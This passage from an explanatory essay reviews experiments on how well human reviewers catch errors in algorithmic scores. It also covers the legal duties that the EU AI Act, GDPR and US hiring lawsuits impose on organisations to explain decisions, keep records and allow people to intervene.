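The monitors failed as an "emergency brake", as Sele and Chugunova conclude, but they had little chance of succeeding. Large errors occurred when a student had done surprisingly well or badly given the nine facts, and nobody could have known this from those facts alone. Participants also tended to leave very high and very low recommendations unchanged, which may partly explain why they intervened least where the errors were largest. The participants were mostly students without training in the task, and they got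 no feedback on their accuracy.

The result is still a warning, because many organisations could easily set up review this way. A personnel officer at the logistics company who sees only the features that went into the 0.71 is in much the same position as the Swiss participants. Calling the planner's manager would probably help the officer more than looking at those features again.

### Do explanations improve review?

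One argument for readable models is that people who can follow a calculation will notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people could see the model's formula. The formula used either two or eight features.

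People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-feature model, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the number of bathrooms per bedroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one, and those who could see the formula made the worst estimates.

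Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, and so they missed the unusual number of bathrooms. In the last experiment, some participants were told on screen that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The participants in these experiments were members of the public with little at stake. A judge who used the same formula every day might learn its weak points, but an organisation can't assume that a readable model will make its reviewers more alert.

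Post-hoc explanations haven't done much better. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites work by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. It also cites an experiment by Lai and Tan in which this happened with explanations that had no basis in how the algorithm worked. More recently, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues similarly found that explanations raised confidence but not accuracy.

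The Allegheny tool gave no reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the model's inputs might have exposed the software fault, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records. An explanation is probably most useful when it points the reviewer to something they can check, as the bank's money-laundering alerts did.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the score

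A reviewer who sees a score first may start from that number and adjust it too little. To avoid this, an organisation can ask for the reviewer's own judgement before it shows them the score. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tried this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also got a verdict from a fictitious AI system, which was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third:

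| Correct answers in the third case | Saw the AI's verdict first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's verdict | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People were much more accurate before they saw the wrong advice, but they lost most of that gain once they saw it. The difference in the second row could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong verdict, while another 67 settled on "medium", so the advice seems to have reduced accuracy mainly by making people doubt a correct judgement.

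Hiding the AI's advice altogether wouldn't solve the problem. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of people who saw its verdict first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. A company that asks reviewers for a judgement before showing them the score should therefore save that judgement and ask for a reason if they change it.

Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen on defendants awaiting trial. People predicted most accurately when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. But *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) points out that these people still did far worse than the algorithm alone. In 66% of cases, their first prediction was already at least as accurate as the algorithm's, so its advice could improve only the remaining third.

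That suggests giving advice only where it is likely to help. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested a related idea in an experiment where people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that its advice would change a decision only when the person was unsure. People who used it did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone, though this was a single experiment with invented stakes.

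### Warnings, planted errors and records of overrides

An organisation can also show reviewers how uncertain a score is. The personnel officer might see that equally accurate models score the route planner anywhere between 0.45 and 0.75. There is less evidence for this than for judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people learned that a computer program was 68% accurate and then seldom changed their predictions in response to its estimates. A general figure like this may lead people to discount good and bad advice alike. A warning about a particular case, like the one about unusual apartments, seems more useful because the reviewer then knows where to look.

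To find out whether reviewers notice mistakes, the organisation can plant some. The logistics company could mix twenty old records with deliberately wrong scores into a personnel officer's work and count how many the officer questions. It should use old or invented records, because a wrong score for a current employee could do real harm. Twenty records would give only a rough estimate. If the officer caught six, the officer's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so the company would need to repeat the test or pool the results of several officers.

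How often officials override a tool in practice is also useful evidence, but the count alone doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes. According to research cited by Agudo and colleagues, officials who use RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures raise doubts about whether officials assess each case afresh. The other 82% of high-risk ratings weren't necessarily mistakes, though, because a high-risk rating doesn't mean that someone will certainly reoffend.

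If the company records a first judgement, it can measure how far a score moves the reviewer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use a standard formula for this:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

An officer who first puts the planner's risk at 30%, sees a score of 70% and settles on 40% has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the score, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. The company can later compare the average weight in cases where the model was close with the average where it was far off. If the two are the same, the officer isn't distinguishing good scores from bad ones.

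Records of overrides can also reveal faults that no single reviewer would notice. Allegheny's workers corrected many individual scores, but nobody discovered the software fault for some time. If the county had compared overrides with the model's inputs, it might have noticed that workers kept overruling low scores for families whose history the system showed as zero. Recording the reasons for overrides would help to distinguish such faults from disagreements about goals that software repairs can't resolve, such as the Virginia judges' leniency towards young people.

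### Can a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

Green argues that governments shouldn't rely on rules that require human oversight. Rubber-stamping isn't enough to satisfy such rules, but none of those Green examined defines what would be. They usually require reviewers to be able to overrule the system and to understand how it works, and Green finds that neither condition reliably improves decisions. Lee and colleagues cite Green's further argument that organisations have repeatedly used oversight requirements to justify systems whose underlying problems they never fixed.

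The Swiss experiment gives some support to this worry, because it suggests that a reviewer can make a system more acceptable without making it better. When people could adjust the recommendations, they chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person more often (the share rose by 7 percentage points from 66%). They were also more confident in their predictions, although these were slightly less accurate. Most participants believed that a person should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions.

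The best argument for keeping human reviewers comes from Allegheny County, where removing the workers would have left nobody to correct the faulty scores. A 2025 study of student advising at Georgia State University by Schechtman and colleagues, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have. Reviewers can also do more than correct predictions, such as listening to someone who objects or showing mercy to a teenager.

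These are good arguments against full automation, but they don't address Green's complaint about the rules. The Allegheny workers succeeded because they had their own sources of information, relevant experience and permission to disagree. A rule that only requires a person to review the score before making a decision provides none of these, and the Kentucky evidence shows that permission to disagree can do harm without the other two.

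Green's most persuasive argument is therefore that organisations relying on reviewers to make a model safe should have to prove that they do. An organisation tests its model before using it, and should test its reviewers in the same way. A rough test is enough for the logistics company, because a wrong score leads only to a twenty-minute conversation with a manager. A welfare agency that stops people's payments should have to show that its caseworkers catch wrong scores in realistic conditions, at their normal working speed.

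## What must organisations explain and record by law?

Under the EU's AI Act, employers will have to choose reviewers with training and authority, but no article sets the share of wrong scores that these reviewers must catch. The law is more specific about what an organisation has to tell people and what it has to keep. Laws on automated decisions impose up to three separate duties:

- Reasons: the person affected can find out why they got a result.
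- Records: someone can later work out what the system did.
- Intervention: a member of staff can question the result and overrule it.

A lender that sends every rejected applicant a clear letter explaining the decision, but deletes its data overnight, has met its duty to explain but not its duty to keep records. Nobody can then check whether the letter was true.

### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

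Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that select job applicants, help decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor and evaluate employees' performance and behaviour. The resignation model probably falls under Annex III because it uses badge times and messages, although the company could argue that it predicts a future choice and doesn't evaluate anyone. Under the Act, the organisation that develops a system is the provider and the one that uses it is the deployer, so a company that builds a model for its own use is both.

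Five articles matter most here. The wording comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | provider | build the system so that it automatically records events in logs |
| 13 | provider | make results clear enough for deployers to interpret, and supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks |
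| 14 | provider | design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 26 | deployer | choose competent reviewers with training and authority, keep logs for at least six months, and tell staff before using the system |
| 86 | deployer | explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected |

The duty to keep logs may not require organisations to record enough to reproduce a score. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Other systems must record events that help people spot risks, notice major modifications and monitor the system in use. A log showing that the model gave the route planner a score of 0.71 on 1 January might meet this requirement, but nobody could recompute the score without the planner's 3,000 feature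 values. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, but this describes the system and needn't contain anyone's score.

Article 13 protects deployers, so an applicant gets nothing from it directly. Even deployers get information on explaining results only "where applicable".

An employer that rents a general-purpose language model to screen applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. The model's developer must then give the employer documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the developer includes this ban in its terms of use, the employer could have all the provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

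### Which articles wait until December 2027

Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed many of them, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, including Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III.

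Article 86 is in a later chapter, and its start date hasn't changed, so people have formally had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment delays Section 1, which contains the rules that define them. A rejected applicant could argue that the legislators kept the Article 86 date on purpose, and an employer could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

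The employer's side seems stronger because, under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until a court decides, an applicant should probably rely on data-protection law instead.

This exemption may matter more than the delay. If the logistics company starts using its 500 trees in November 2027 and never changes their design, it could stay outside these rules indefinitely. It is unclear whether refitting the trees every year would count as a significant change. If it does, the company has a reason to keep an outdated model, and the Chicago arrest predictions showed that an old model can badly overestimate risk.

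### What a credit-scoring company has to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. They can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

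A scoring company may have to follow these rules even if its client makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The same court ruled on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case concerned the Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down for poor credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the decision.

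An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought the customer needed at least her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt that list. It held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, however complicated the calculation. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

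If the company used one score to refuse her and sent her another, it must also explain the difference. It can hardly do that without a record of the first calculation, so in practice the duty to give reasons depends on reproducibility.

The ruling leaves the customer partly dependent on the company's honesty. She can check whether her address and date of birth are right, but she can't rerun the model to see whether a different address would have changed the score. A regulator or court with access to the model could run that test for her.

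### Is a hiring score a consumer report?

US federal law has no close equivalent of Article 86, so two job applicants are trying to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that compile reports about people for lenders, landlords and employers. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. According to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), Kistler and Bhaumik allege that these scores are secret consumer reports and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications.

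If the plaintiffs win, Eightfold may have to tell applicants about the report, get their authorisation, and let them see, dispute and correct it before an employer acts on it (*Scoring Applicants?*, National Law Review, 2026). The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the software is biased. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* puts damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a case with a million applicants and one such violation each could cost $100 million to $1 billion.

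Eightfold denies the allegations. Skye Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that, according to a company spokesperson, Eightfold uses only information that applicants provide or employers share, and doesn't scrape social media. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that a company doesn't become a reporting agency by selling software in which customers store personal data, and that legislators should settle the matter.

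The case may depend on where the data come from. Eightfold looks like a software supplier if it only processes the applications an employer receives, but much more like a credit bureau if it adds facts from elsewhere, as the applicants allege. In 2024, a federal agency issued guidance that supported the applicants' position by treating algorithmic hiring scores as likely consumer reports, but it later withdrew the guidance. The case has moved to a federal court, according to Daily Dot's *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Scored Job Applicants Using Billions of Data Points*. No court seems to have ruled on the main question yet.

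A victory would help applicants correct false facts more than it would help them understand their scores. An applicant could find out that the report lists the wrong job title without learning how much the title affected the score. The law would probably not help the route planner, because the logistics company scores its own staff from its own records and does not sell reports.

### Discrimination by screening software

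In a lawsuit against Workday, another supplier of hiring software, Derek Mobley alleges that the company's tools discriminate against older, disabled and Black applicants. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday over seven years. Workday denies the allegation and has argued that the employers who use its software make the hiring decisions.

Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers, because its software did work that the employers' staff would traditionally have done. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary permission for a nationwide group claim, which could cover millions of applicants over 40. Selena Hill reports in *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* that in June 2026 Workday failed to get the case dismissed. Workday must now also face claims under Californian law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit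 Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). None of these rulings is a finding of discrimination.

A case like this needs different evidence from a request for reasons. Suppose screening software passes 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 but 150 of 1,000 older ones. An older applicant can point to that gap without knowing how the software works. Showing the gap requires records of everyone's results, because even a perfect explanation of one applicant's score would not reveal it.

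Lawyers call such a gap disparate impact when it results from a practice that formally treats everyone alike. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing the law against disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the main US statute on workplace discrimination. The memo doesn't prevent private lawsuits, but it probably makes federal enforcement less likely and state law more important.

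State and city rules so far cover only parts of the problem:

- New York City has required yearly bias audits and notice to applicants since 2023, and Illinois and Colorado prohibit tools that discriminate unlawfully, according to Assodigitale's *Assunzioni automatizzate, nuova causa contro il software Eightfold AI* (2026).
- Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut that carry out mass layoffs have had to disclose in writing whether AI contributed to them, as Mills reports.
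- California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 947, would stop employers from firing or disciplining workers on the basis of AI alone, and would require a notice of workers' data rights after a decision. It was awaiting the governor's signature, due by 30 September 2026, when Mills described it.

The Californian bill comes closest to imposing a duty to intervene, but a manager who approves every dismissal without reading the file might still satisfy its ban on using AI "alone".

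### Testing the duties on the route planner's score

Article 86 and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions probably wouldn't cover the managers' list, because a twenty-minute conversation with a manager hardly counts as a significant effect. The planner could still request their own personal data under the GDPR. That should include the score, since the EU judges treated the Austrian customer's credit profile as data she could access.

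Now suppose the company starts to use the model for promotions and passes over the planner because of the 0.71. If the new rules apply, the company could offer several things:

| What the company can produce | Reasons for the planner | Records of the score |
|---|---|---|
| ranking of features across the workforce | no | no |
| ranking of features for the planner's own score | partly | no |
| saved model version | no | partly |
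| rerun of the saved model on the planner's saved data | no | yes |
| rerun with one fact changed | probably | yes, if the company also saves the original |

A ranking across the workforce might help reviewers interpret results, which is the purpose of Article 13, but the planner can't learn anything about their own case from it. A ranking for the planner's own score is more relevant to them, though it can change with the comparison group. The company can do little with the saved model unless it also has the planner's data from the day of scoring. Reproducing the score exactly proves that the company has kept the right material. Rerunning the model with a pay rise added to the planner's data shows how the score would change, which is the kind of explanation that the EU judges suggested.

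None of these gives anyone the power to overrule the score. For that, the company needs a reviewer who has the authority to change it and has relevant information the model didn't use.

Article 86 covers the decision as well as the score. The company would have to explain what role the 0.71 played, including any cut-off, and whether personnel staff had edited the list. The Dutch police station could not have given a truthful explanation of this kind from its managers' slides, because the intelligence officers had replaced the predictions without telling anyone.

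Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. The model predicts resignations over twelve months, so the company could delete a log before it finds out whether the prediction was right. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for this model should arguably be at least a year, plus time for complaints.

### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The EU judges held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A country can't exempt all trade secrets, as Austrian law generally did. This seems a fair compromise, and it would have helped the Houston teachers, whose school district couldn't see the model. It does require regulators with enough skill to examine a model. Telling a single customer that a different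 answer would have changed the result reveals little, although a competitor who collected thousands of such statements could start to reconstruct the model.

Staff can game features they control, such as their choice of words in messages, but the planner can't fake a pay rise in the payroll records. And a lender should be glad if borrowers respond to an explanation by paying off debts. So the risk of gaming is a better reason to drop features that people can easily manipulate than to keep a whole model secret. An organisation can also give each person reasons after the decision without publishing the full list in advance.

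The European Parliament and Council postponed the EU's rules on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which risked a significant increase in the cost of compliance. This is a good reason to give companies time to prepare, but it does little to justify keeping poor records in the meantime. Saving 3,000 features for each of 5,000 employees produces 15 million numbers, or about 120 megabytes at eight bytes each, which costs almost nothing to store.

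The more serious drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk to privacy. Staff have to write the documentation, answer requests and review cases, which is a heavier burden for a small firm than for a bank. The saved data also include sensitive facts about people's pay and messages, which someone could steal or misuse. The AI Act lets data-protection law override the six-month minimum for logs, so a company can't justify keeping everything forever on the grounds that an auditor might want it. The company would have much less to keep and explain if it used the five-line points score.
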